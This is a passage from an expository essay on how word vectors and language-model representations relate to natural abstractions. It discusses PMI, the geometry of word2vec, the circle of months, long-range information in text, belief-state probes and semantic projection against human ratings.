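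|---|---|---|---|
| cat / dog / car | 1.585 | 0.514 | 0 |
| cat + dog / car | 0.918 | 0.512 | 0.002 |
| cat + car / dog | 0.918 | 0.143 | 0.371 |
| cat + dog + car | 0 | 0 | 0.514 |

Merging "cat" with "dog" gives a combined row of 15, 15 and 2, which describes both words well, while merging "cat" with "car" gives 9, 8 and 15, which describes neither. Both mergers save the same number of bits about the word, but merging "cat" with "car" loses about 185 times as much information about the context.

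If each word must belong wholly to one group, the best grouping depends on β. When β is below about 1.8, all the words belong in a single group. Between about 1.8 and 330, "cat" and "dog" belong together and "car" belongs apart. Above about 330, the small difference between "cat" and "dog" helps prediction enough to justify storing it. A cluster like "cat" and "dog" is a compact summary of its words for predicting context.

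The result depends on which contexts one counts. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) gives an invented table that includes the context "bark", which occurs 77 times with "dog" and 4 times with "cat". The cosine similarity between the rows for "dog" and "cat" is only about 0.61. That is still far higher than the 0.06 between "cat" and "bird", but keeping cats and dogs apart would help a program that had to predict barking.

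### From groups to distances

Language models don't usually store groups. They store vectors, and researchers look for groups afterwards. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, connects the two. It is the logarithm of how much more often a word and a context occur together than chance predicts:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))]

In the example, chance predicts that each pair will occur 16 × 16 / 48 = 5.33 times. "Cat" and "fur" occur together 8 times, which is 1.5 times as often, so their PMI is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585. "Cat" and "engine" occur together less often than chance predicts, so their PMI is negative. Using the contexts in the order fur, vet, engine, the vectors are:

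cat = (0.585, 0.392, −2.415)

dog = (0.392, 0.585, −2.415)

car = (−2.415, −2.415, 1.392)

The cosine similarity is about 0.99 between "cat" and "dog" and about −0.62 between "cat" and "car". The average PMI over all 48 occurrences is 0.514 bits, which is exactly the information that the words carry about their contexts. So words that can be merged with little loss of information also have vectors that point the same way, and both the loss and the vectors are calculated from the same counts.

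"Cat" and "dog" are close here although the table doesn't record whether they ever appear together. "Cat" and "fur" do appear together, which makes a number in the table high, but their vectors would be similar only if "fur" had the same neighbours as "cat".

Word2vec never draws up such a table. In its most studied version, it reads through text and gives each word two vectors, one for when it is the word in the middle and one for when it is a neighbour. Training raises the dot product (the top of the cosine formula) for pairs that really occur near each other, and lowers it for pairs picked at random. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that this amounts to factorising a table of PMI values, which means rebuilding a large table by multiplying two smaller ones. If vectors could fit the data perfectly, the dot product would be

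w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

where k is the number of random pairs used for each real one.

This formula makes sense if one thinks of training as learning to tell real pairs from random ones. If k is 5, the 48 real pairs in the example come with 240 random pairs, of which about 26.7 would be "cat" with "fur". The real text has 8, so the odds that a given "cat"–"fur" pair is real are 8 to 26.7, or 0.3, which is the ratio of 1.5 divided by k. Training brings the dot product close to the logarithm of these odds, so dividing by k becomes subtracting log k.

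If two words have almost identical rows in the PMI table, their vectors must have almost the same dot product with every context vector. When the context vectors point in enough different directions, this is possible only if the two words' vectors are almost the same. The vectors for "cat" and "dog" can therefore end up close together without any label identifying both as animals.

### Broad patterns come first

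Models have far too few numbers to fit the full table perfectly. For 10,000 words, the table has 100 million cells, while a model with 200 numbers per word has only 2 million. So training must lose most of the detail, and Levy and Goldberg's formula doesn't determine which detail is lost.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked this out for a simplified version of word2vec. In their version, each word has just one vector, and training aims at a slightly different table:

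M = (P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)) / ½ (P(i, j) + P(i) P(j))

For pairs that are about as common as chance predicts, M is close to PMI. For "cat" and "fur", M is 0.4 and PMI, using natural logarithms, is 0.405. The two differ most for pairs that never occur together. For those pairs, M is −2 but PMI is minus infinity, so when a method tries to reproduce PMI, much of the fitting goes toward rare pairs.

They then solved the equations for how the vectors change during training. If the vectors start very small, the program learns one direction at a time, starting with the one that explains the most of the table. When they trained on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the three strongest directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. The eleventh or so was about warfare. By the hundredth, the words nearest to the direction no longer had an obvious theme.

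The simplified version is a good approximation of word2vec. On a standard test of analogies (man is to woman as king is to what?), word2vec scored 68.0%, the simplified version 65.1%, and direct factorisation of M 66.3%. Directly factorising PMI scored 8.4%. Setting the negative PMI values to zero first raised that to 50.6%, and nearly matched word2vec on a test of word similarity (0.740 against 0.744). Word2vec would learn PMI if it had unlimited dimensions, but PMI is a poor guide to what it learns in practice. Levy and Goldberg had also found that direct factorisation could match word2vec on similarity but not on analogies. The theory by Karkada and colleagues relies on a particular weighting of word pairs, which word2vec's usual settings only approximate.

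Learning broad patterns first also explains why clusters form a hierarchy. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) considers a simple network that learns the properties of plants and animals. The distinction between plants and animals explains more of the training data than the distinctions between birds and fish or between flowers and trees, so the network learns it earlier. A model with small vectors, or one whose training stops early, will therefore have the broad categories without the finer ones. This is like using a low β in the information bottleneck, except that vector size and training length set the limit instead of β.

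### The circle of months

Word vectors also form shapes other than clusters. In many language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived this circle from word counts.

They observed that how often two months appear together depends mostly on the gap between them. April and May go together about as much as September and October do. So every month has the same pattern of associations, moved round the calendar. They proved that when the counts have this symmetry, the strongest two coordinates for month number m are proportional to

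cos(2πm / 12) and sin(2πm / 12)

These are the coordinates of twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. Further coordinates contain faster waves, which add smaller ripples to the circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve. For places, it gives a curved sheet from which one can read latitude and longitude. The predicted shapes closely matched the vectors of word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of large language models.

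The vectors for the months can form a circle entirely because of shared neighbours, which also explain the closeness of "cat" and "dog". Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on phrases such as "June and July" by removing all the counts of one month appearing with another from a table of 25,000 Wikipedia words. The vectors still formed a circle in the right order. (The test left out May, which is also an ordinary verb.) The order survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

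To explain this, the paper introduces a latent variable, t, for the time of year. Each word has a favourite time, and its probability rises and falls around it:

P(word | t) = P(word) × (1 + g(t − favourite time))

Suppose that how often each word appears depends on the time of year, and that words otherwise occur independently of each other. If each word is 50% more common than usual at its peak and 50% less common half a year later, with a smooth wave in between, then two words whose peaks are a month apart will occur together about 11% more often than chance predicts. Two words whose peaks are six months apart will occur together 12.5% less often. The season alone produces these patterns, without any word having to refer to another. Because thousands of words follow the seasons, removing the 144 entries for pairs of months from the co-occurrence table makes little difference.

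In this model, the season is a mediator in the sense used for natural latents, but this is assumed rather than tested. The season is also far from redundant, since one mention of skiing doesn't determine the month. The experiment shows that many different words contain overlapping evidence about the same hidden quantity, which is a weaker but still useful result.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other kinds of symmetry. For example, moving a musical chord up or down in pitch, or inverting it, turns it into another chord. This symmetry implies that learned chord vectors will contain the circle of fifths, the ring in which musicians traditionally arrange keys. In both papers, the shape comes from the statistics of the data, so different programs trained on similar data should learn similar shapes. Neither theory requires programs and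 people to have anything else in common.

### What carries over to large language models

Current large language models differ from word2vec in two main ways. They learn by predicting the next token from everything before it instead of comparing pairs of neighbours, and they use a transformer, which repeatedly replaces each word's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors around it. Grindrod and colleagues argue that these differences aren't fundamental, because the models still start with a vector that captures how a word is distributed across a large body of text. They add that chatbots do depart from this approach to the extent that they have been trained further on human feedback.

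Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, give a mathematical reason to expect similar clusters. They consider a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, where a context is now the whole string of words so far. A cell contains 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text, and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its cells. If a model is flexible enough and trained for long enough, its word vectors come to reflect the strongest patterns in this table. Words that follow the same strings therefore get similar vectors.

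They illustrated this with sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is ...". The strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the second mainly separated mammals from other animals. A small transformer trained on this sort of data had learned to tell plants from animals after 20 passes through it. Between the 40th and 200th passes, it learned finer distinctions, such as which organisms live in water. The simpler networks had learned in the same order.

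The table in this theory records whether a word can follow a context, but not how often. If it were built from the counts for "cat", "dog" and "car", every cell would contain a 1, and the three words would be indistinguishable. The theory works because real contexts are longer than a single word. "The vet trimmed the fur of the" rules out "car", which "vet" alone doesn't. So a model that predicts the next token can use much more specific evidence than pair counts, even when the resulting clusters look alike.

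Zhao and Thrampoulidis also looked at GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Combinations of several directions in its word vectors picked out groups of words with recognisable meanings. This supports the theory only weakly, since many theories predict that related words will form groups. The mathematics assumes that each vector has at least as many numbers as there are words in the vocabulary, which is rarely true in practice. It also assumes that training can set the vector for each context freely, and does not explain how a transformer produces that vector. The exact result about the order of learning holds for a simpler measure of error than the one language models are normally trained with.

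The evidence from months is more specific, because the theory predicts a particular shape for their vectors and large language models have it. This may be because networks tend to learn simple patterns between pairs of words before more complicated ones, and then build on them. When a prompt makes it clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months' vectors becomes more circular as they pass through the model's layers. Karkada and colleagues report that their theory, which is based on pairs of words, doesn't explain this change.

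As in word2vec, words with similar contexts tend to get similar vectors in language models, the models learn broad distinctions early, and the vectors form some of the same shapes. The exact formula relating dot products to PMI is specific to word2vec.

### The choice of context changes the neighbours

People who build word vectors usually define a word's context as a window of a chosen number of words on either side. In the sentence "The vet weighed the frightened dog before the operation", a window of one word gives "dog" the contexts "frightened" and "before". Words that often share such contexts, such as "cat" or "child", can replace "dog" in a sentence. A window of five words also includes "vet" and "operation", which occur in the same passages as "clinic" and "anaesthetic". Narrow windows therefore tend to group words that can replace one another, while wide windows tend to group words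 that belong to the same topic.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, instead chose context words by their grammatical relation to the target word, such as that between a verb and its object, however far apart the two were in the sentence. The resulting vectors reflected topic less and function more. *A Deeper Look into Dependency-Based Word Embeddings* (2018) gives the example of Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books. It is close to Dumbledore, the school's headmaster, when the vectors are trained with ordinary windows, but close to Sunnydale, the setting of the television series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, when they are trained with grammatical contexts. Likewise, the nearest neighbours of "Florida" change from places within Florida to other American states.

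Training a model on grammatical contexts produces groups of words that are closer to categories. Such a model placed "Hogwarts" near "Sunnydale", which is the same kind of thing, rather than near "Dumbledore", which is associated with it. The neighbours of "dog" differed in the same way, with "kennel" close to it in one model and "puppy" in another.

Brown, Yee and colleagues compared eight sets of static vectors with 19 sets of human ratings in *Investigating the Extent to which Distributional Semantics Models Capture a Broad Range of Semantic Relations*. The vectors were best at capturing similarity, such as that between a chair and a sofa. Word2vec did best on similarity, but GloVe did best on relations between the parts of an event, such as serving and a customer. They also cite a 2022 study by Wingfield and Connell, in which wider context windows improved the match with human data on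 things that go together, such as a dog and a leash. No single set of vectors is best for every relation, so the result of a comparison with human concepts depends partly on whether the researcher chose a suitable context.

Similarity of context doesn't show whether two words are opposites. "Hot" and "cold" both fit "The water is too ___", "a ___ drink" and "unusually ___ weather". Relabeling the rows of the earlier table "hot", "cold" and "guilty", and the columns "weather", "water" and "verdict", wouldn't change the arithmetic. "Hot" and "cold" would have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and merging them would lose only 0.002 bits of information about the context.

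In larger collections of text, other contexts help to separate "hot" and "cold". For example, people shiver when they are cold and sweat when they are hot. But the two words also share many contexts, so a method that groups words by context will tend to put opposites together. This partly matches human thought. "Hot" and "cold" are both about temperature, and people who hear "light" in a word-association task often reply "dark". Still, the difference between hot and cold matters a great deal to someone about to get into a bath, and a summary designed to predict neighbouring words can discard it with little loss of accuracy.

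### Nearby and distant information

In both the information bottleneck and the natural abstraction hypothesis, a good summary of something keeps what helps to predict something else and discards the rest. The cluster of "cat" and "dog" nearly meets one of the two conditions for a natural latent, which is that it mediates between word and context. Once the cluster is known, the particular word provides only 0.002 bits more about the context.

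It does much worse on redundancy. Seeing only the context "fur", "vet" or "engine" still leaves an average of 0.406 of the original 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the cluster. A longer passage would usually give more clues. However, the bottleneck favors any information that improves prediction enough to outweigh the complexity it adds, even if the cluster can't be recovered from the context.

The larger difference is that Wentworth's hypothesis concerns information that still matters far away, after many intermediate steps have destroyed the rest, while the context in word2vec is only a few words on either side. Much of the information that helps predict nearby words is of little use further away. For example, whether a noun begins with a vowel sound helps to predict whether the word before it is "a" or "an", and almost nothing else. When Zhao and Thrampoulidis built their table from small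 samples of children's stories and Wikipedia, most of the clusters they could interpret were grammatical, such as past-tense verbs and prepositions. These clusters are good summaries for predicting the next word, but it isn't obvious that an alien studying the same world would need them as concepts.

The bottleneck requires someone to choose what is relevant by choosing Y, whereas in the hypothesis physics settles this by determining which information reaches distant places. A different choice of Y can place Hogwarts near Sunnydale instead of Dumbledore. This dependence on choice fits the weaker, "useful" version of the hypothesis, in which the world has many good summaries, better than it fits the version with a unique set. A defender of uniqueness could reply that short windows are the wrong choice, and that the clusters worth comparing with human concepts are those that remain as the context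 grows longer.

Finally, the account doesn't explain the counts it starts with. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge that a word's meaning may determine where people use it, rather than the reverse. On that view, word vectors recover meanings from the patterns they leave in text. The mathematics works equally well whether the pattern in words for animals comes from the animals themselves or from people's ideas about them.

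## Do models' representations summarise what matters far away in a text?

Words that are far apart in a text still help to predict each other, but only a little. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, measured how many bits of information one character provides about another as the gap between them grows. The number fell roughly as a power law in English and French text, a piece by Bach and a human chromosome, so each doubling of the gap cut it by about the same proportion.

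This is slow compared with a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. In a typical chain, the shared information falls by the same proportion with every extra symbol of distance. In the example that Lin and Tegmark plotted, about 63% of what remains is lost every 6 symbols, and after 60 symbols less than one part in 20,000 is left.

Lin and Tegmark proposed that dependence between words persists over longer distances in text than in a chain because text has the structure of a tree. A book divides into chapters, chapters into paragraphs, and paragraphs into sentences. To get from one word to another, one can climb to a part that contains both and come back down. If every part splits in two, words 1,000 places apart are about 20 steps apart on the tree. If each step preserves 90% of the dependence, about 12% remains after 20 steps, whereas a chain of 1,000 such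 steps would leave nothing measurable. Doubling the distance between words adds two steps to the path, which always reduces the remaining dependence by 19%, so dependence falls with distance as a power law.

Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, tested this explanation on the grammatical trees of English and Japanese sentences, and it failed. Dependence didn't fall off along the trees in the way the explanation requires, and the trees were too lopsided for distant words to be only a few steps apart. The structure of whole texts might still explain the power law, but collections of texts with that structure marked up are too small to test this.

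Some of the long-range information also has little to do with meaning. Lin and Tegmark noted that HTML-like markup seemed to account for most of it in their Wikipedia sample, and poems for most of it in their French sample. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) reproduced the Wikipedia result but expressed doubt that the method works on ordinary prose. Nakaishi and colleagues list many other studies that found slow decay, so the decay probably is slow.

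### Passages share more than single words do

The information shared by two individual symbols, such as words, is a poor guide to how much information two longer parts of a text share. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that repeats one randomly chosen word forever. Any word in it completely determines any other, however far away, but two long stretches share no more information than two single words do.

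They therefore measured how much the first half of a passage helps to predict the second. They asked a language model how probable the second half was with the first half in view, and how probable it was without. The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the texts were Wikipedia articles and books from before 1919. Over thousands of tokens, the shared information grew as a power of the length L:

I(first half; second half) ∝ L^β

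Estimates of β in earlier studies range from about 0.5 to 0.95. When a text is made 100 times as long, its halves share 10 times as much information if β is 0.5, and about 79 times as much if β is 0.95. The halves were adjacent, so some of the shared information is local, such as that between the two parts of a sentence cut in the middle. But this local part doesn't keep growing with the length of the text, so the growth must come from relationships between words further apart.

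A natural latent that mediates between two passages must contain at least as many bits as the passages share, so no summary of fixed size can mediate between longer and longer passages. The summary can still become smaller in proportion to the text. When the text becomes 100 times as long, the shared information per word falls by 90% if β is 0.5, but only by about 20% if β is 0.95. Wentworth's claim that distant information fits into a compact summary is therefore more plausible if β is 0.5, but Chen and colleagues think their estimates of β are probably too low.

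Curves like these measure how much information distant parts of a text share, but not what that information is about. Topic, characters and register (how formal or technical the writing is) are the obvious candidates. If "Ahab" appears on page 10 of a novel, "Ahab" and "whale" are more likely on page 400. A contract that uses "hereinafter" on its first page will probably use "pursuant to" on its last. Even a feature that looks purely grammatical can persist, since a story that starts in the past tense usually stays in it. These examples don't show how much of the shared information each kind accounts for.

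### A two-topic example

Suppose a text has one of two equally likely topics, and each word is either type A or type B. Each word is type A with probability 0.7 under the first topic and 0.3 under the second. Given the topic, the words are independent, so the topic accounts for all of the statistical dependence between any two parts of the text.

How redundant the topic is depends on the size of the parts. After one word of type A, the odds on the first topic are 7 to 3, and the remaining uncertainty is

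−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.881 bits

out of the original 1 bit. Each further A multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each B divides them by 7/3. A passage with 15 As and 10 Bs therefore gives odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. Averaged over all the passages of 25 words that could occur, the remaining uncertainty is 0.070 bits.

| | Single words | Passages of 25 words |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty left about the topic | 0.88 bits | 0.07 bits |
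| Chance that the more common type suggests the wrong topic | 30% | 1.7% |
| Information that two of them share | 0.019 bits | at least 0.86 bits |
| Limit on the uncertainty about the topic, given any other exact mediator | 1.76 bits | 0.14 bits |

The last row applies the theorem that a mediator approximately determines anything redundant, to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Both columns use the same topic but different observables. For passages, the limit is small enough that any other latent variable that fully explains what the passages share must nearly determine the topic, so two minds that model the passages correctly can't disagree much about it. For single words, the limit is larger than the 1 bit the topic contains, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

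Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations in this way. A thousand rolls of a loaded die give a poor error bound when each roll counts as a separate observable. They suggest comparing the first 500 rolls with the last 500, since either batch is enough to estimate the loading.

In this example, type A is like a word cluster because its words occur in similar texts. But the type of a single word does not summarise distant information. Even someone who knows the topic has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the next word is type A or type B. The proportion of type A words in a passage is much more informative than the type of any one word. The words in a cluster can therefore reveal a natural latent even if the cluster label of each word is not itself a natural latent. If models summarise distant information, some of the evidence should be in their representations of passages, and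 clusters of single words would show it only indirectly.

Inferring the topic of a real passage with the same confidence takes more than 25 words, because words in real text aren't independent even once the topic is known. For example, "York" adds little evidence about the topic after "New". There are also far more than two possible topics, and a text can shift from one to another.

### What networks learn by predicting the next symbol

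A contextual representation can contain a summary of a passage because it depends on everything the model has read so far. To test whether training on prediction produces such summaries, we need data for which the ideal summary is known. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated such data with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few states and emits a symbol at each move, and an observer sees the symbols but not the states.

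An ideal predictor keeps track of a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Suppose a machine repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit, and an observer who doesn't know where in the pattern it started sees a 1. The odds are 2 to 1 that this was the fixed 1 and not the random bit. If another 1 follows, the observer knows that the second 1 was the random bit, because a 0 always comes after it. In general, the update is

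η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

Here η is the list of probabilities before the symbol x, and η′ is the list afterwards. T(x) gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so dividing by the result makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Once the observer knows the belief state, earlier symbols don't help to predict anything later.

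Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on symbols from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits A, B or C. A belief state is a set of probabilities for the three hidden states, and the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The researchers fitted a linear probe, a regression that predicts these probabilities from the network's internal vector of 64 numbers, and its output reproduced the fractal. A probe fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%, and the fractal disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input.

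A network trained on a second process also keeps more information than it needs to predict the next bit. The process emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues tested how closely the distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states and the distances between next-bit predictions. R², which is 1 for a perfect linear fit and 0 for none, was 0.95 for belief states and 0.31 for next-bit predictions. Their explanation is that a distinction with no effect on the next bit may affect a later one, so a network that dropped it would make worse predictions further on.

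Only some of the information in the belief state concerns distant text. In the three-bit process, any two bits on their own share no information, but a long enough passage reveals the position in the three-step cycle, because every third bit follows the rule only when counted from the right position. That position is never lost, so it is very nearly a natural latent between distant passages, worth log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits. The belief state contains the position, but it also contains the most recent bits, which stop mattering as soon as the cycle restarts. Mess3 has no cycle, and Lin and Tegmark proved that information about the hidden state fades exponentially in such a process. Finding the fractal therefore shows that the network summarises the past to predict the future, but mostly the near future.

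The toy processes had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while a language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that an exact belief state for natural language would need more numbers than a model's vectors contain, so a real model would have to compress it. They leave open what the model would keep, which is the subject of the natural abstraction hypothesis. The toy experiments can't test that hypothesis because their networks had room for the full belief state.

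### From toy processes to language models

Several later studies extend the toy result. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes an algorithm by which attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier tokens, can update beliefs. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies the approach to interacting agents. In other work from 2026, Shai's group generated text from several hidden processes at once, and the transformer kept a belief state for each process in a nearly separate set of directions. The theorems about redundancy don't settle how shared information divides into separate concepts. This result is a small piece of evidence on that question, but the researchers had built the separate processes into the data.

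In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved from toy networks to six existing language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models strings of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Three-quarters of these processes were new, so the language models had almost certainly never seen them. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, compared with values close to zero for shuffled and random belief states.

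The models therefore built these summaries while reading, without any training on the processes, but the researchers had chosen processes that the models could predict well. The summaries' effect was also rather local. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as accurately as an ideal predictor that uses only the last three to five letters, though its internal vectors seemed to contain more information than it used for its predictions.

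Another result from the same experiment is more relevant to distant information. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters before levelling off. Over those letters, a model can gradually infer which process generated the string, and the process stays the same throughout, like the topic in the two-topic example. Probes trained on one version of a process also worked better on similar versions than on dissimilar ones, so the vectors contained information specific to the process. Nobody has checked whether the process itself behaves as a natural latent in these vectors.

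Strings of letters are very different from prose. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a variable in ordinary-looking writing. As a "teacher" model wrote, he pushed its internal vectors in one of eight directions, each representing one state of the variable. He took the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as sums of a few recurring directions, called features. At each token, the variable had a 95% chance of staying in its current state and otherwise moved to a neighbouring state on a ring. He then trained a new transformer on about 102 million tokens of this text.

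A probe recovered the ideal belief state from the new model with an R² of 0.49, and picked the right state 58% of the time. An ideal observer with full knowledge of the teacher would be right 76% of the time, and guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. But a control model, trained on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the new model's R² therefore came from recognising the traces that each state leaves in the text, and only about 0.08 came from learning how the states follow one another.

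The ring itself is harder to explain away. Jerpelea averaged the model's vectors for each state, using only the part of each document before the first change of state, so the averages could not carry over information from a neighbouring state. He tested how well the eight averages fitted a circle under each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best for the model trained on the ring, but not for either control model. The circle explained 38% of the variation between the averages. The eight directions had been chosen to be unrelated, so the order must have come from how the states followed one another in the text, much as the circle of months comes from the seasons.

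Even this variable doesn't keep its state for long. After 100 tokens, the probability that it is in the same state is only about 18%, compared with 12.5% by chance. The experiment used one ring and one teacher model, and the variable was artificial. It shows that a transformer can learn such a variable, but doesn't show which ones it learns from ordinary writing.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for belief states in a model trained on ordinary text, Google's Gemma-2-9B. He grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder into clusters and kept 13 in which the combined activity of the features seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape. If the position within the shape really expresses a mixture of beliefs, it should predict the next token better than any single feature can. Five of the 13 clusters passed this test under at least one of two conditions,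 and none of three random clusters did, according to the paper's text and the values in its table. (The table's caption says that one random cluster passed.)

This is weak evidence because it rests on only three random clusters. If five of the 16 clusters passed, and real and random clusters were equally likely to pass, all three random ones would fail about 29% of the time. The clusters that survived the initial screening also differed in size, although the random ones had started with the same spread of sizes as the real ones. Two of the three random clusters had about 50 features, while the largest of the 13 real ones had 26. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

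The most promising cluster seemed to distinguish first, second and third person. Others appeared to track register or the grammatical role of words. Person and register can stay the same for many pages, so these clusters could plausibly summarise distant information, but a word's grammatical role rarely matters beyond its sentence. The test can't distinguish these two kinds of cluster because it scores clusters only on the next token.

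### A direct test

A more direct test would score clusters using passages that are far apart in a text. One could choose two passages, X₁ and X₂, from each of many long documents, each perhaps 200 words long and with 1,000 words between them, and give each X₁ a label, Λ. A test of passage representations could average the model's internal vectors over each X₁, sort the averages into groups with k-means, and use the group as the label. A test of word clusters could label each X₁ with the cluster whose words are most over-represented in it.

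Because the label comes from X₁, X₁ determines it exactly. The redundancy error is then the uncertainty about the label that remains after reading only the distant passage:

redundancy error = H(Λ | X₂)

One can estimate this by training a classifier to guess the label from X₂. The mediation error is the information that the two passages share beyond what the label accounts for:

mediation error = I(X₁; X₂) − [H(Λ) − H(Λ | X₂)]

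Suppose the passages share 20 bits and there are 32 equally common labels, so the label carries 5 bits. If X₂ leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, the redundancy error is 1 bit. The label then accounts for 4 of the 20 shared bits, and the mediation error is 16 bits. Such a label is fairly redundant but a poor mediator. No choice of 32 labels could bring the mediation error below 15 bits. A realistic summary of a passage would probably need several labels, such as one for topic and one for register.

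The test compares the model's clusters with random groups of words that have the same sizes and similar word frequencies. Random groups will do better than nothing, since almost any word is more common in some documents than in others, so the evidence is the difference between the two and how it changes as the gap grows. If the model's clusters are ahead only at short gaps, they summarise nearby text. If they stay ahead at gaps of thousands of words, they summarise the long-range information that the hypothesis is about. One could score human categories, such as birds and furniture, in the same way to see whether they account for the same distant information as the model's clusters do.

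The total shared information, I(X₁; X₂), is the hardest part to measure. Chen and colleagues' method used adjacent passages, and a gap between passages may distort a language model's predictions. The total is the same for every grouping of the same passages, so an error in it cancels out in comparisons between real and random clusters. The error would still affect any claim that a cluster is close to being a natural latent in absolute terms.

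Researchers could still dispute the choice of passages. According to Millidge (2021), *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, an abstraction is good or bad only relative to a set of questions, and it "leaks" to the extent that its answers differ from the full system's. Millidge suggests that natural abstractions are those that work for many different questions. The test should therefore vary passage length, the gap and document type. A cluster that does well in only one setting would be weak support for the hypothesis.

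A search of research preprints found no paper reporting this test on a language model. The search did not cover blogs and forums, where much of the work on natural latents first appears.

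## How closely do the representations match human judgements of meaning?

Two minds with the same concepts should agree about which words belong together and what the things in each group are like. Most people would call a dolphin and an alligator similar in size, somewhat different in intelligence and very different in how dangerous they are. The cosine similarity between the two words' vectors is a single number, so it can't match all three judgements.

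### Several scales in one set of vectors

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, used the dolphin and the alligator to introduce a way round this problem. To order animals by size, they draw a line through the vector space from "small" to "large" and find how far along it each animal lies. They call this semantic projection. The score for a horse is a dot product:

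size of horse = horse · (large − small)

In practice, they averaged nine such lines, which connect "small", "little" and "tiny" with "large", "big" and "huge".

Subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" removes what the words have in common, such as their use in describing physical objects. Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for this shared usage and one for size, with large = (5, 2), small = (5, −1), elephant = (2, 4) and mouse = (4, 1). The dot product with "large" alone is 18 for the elephant and 22 for the mouse, which wrongly ranks the mouse as larger. The dot product with the difference, (0, 3), is 12 for the elephant and 3 for the mouse.

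Grand and colleagues tested the method on GloVe vectors learned from 42 billion tokens of web text. They asked 1,400 people to rate things in nine categories, such as animals, sports and cities, on features such as danger, speed and cost. They analysed 52 combinations of category and feature, after dropping four on which people's ratings were too noisy. The median correlation between the vectors' scores and the average human ratings was 0.47. When they used only one end of each scale, the median fell to 0.06. For a typical combination, the
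 vectors' scores ordered 65% of pairs the same way as the human ratings, compared with 50% for guessing.

The correlation with human ratings varied widely. It was 0.94 for first names rated by gender, but −0.15 for cities rated by cost and −0.12 for professions rated by whether people do them indoors or outdoors. The representations matched ratings of danger in every category tested, but matched ratings of intelligence in only some. The average ratings from one half of the participants typically correlated at 0.94 with those from the other half, so disagreement between people doesn't explain the poor matches. Grand and colleagues suggest that people may rarely write about some properties, or may use inconsistent words for them.

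The successes depended only partly on easy cases such as whales and mice. Among the 32 combinations with clearly significant results, removing the ten most extreme items reduced the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47. Human ratings also became less reliable without those items, and the two declines did not differ significantly.

GloVe dates from 2014, and researchers can now ask a model directly how large something is. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the size of what thousands of words refer to. Its ratings agreed with individual people's ratings at least as well as people agreed with one another. Semantic projection is still useful for interpreting word clusters, because it shows that vectors can contain information that can't be read from the distances between them.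 A model may therefore have the relevant information even when its clusters match human judgements poorly.

### Choosing the odd one out

In semantic projection, the researcher decides which feature matters. The odd-one-out task leaves this to the participant, who sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

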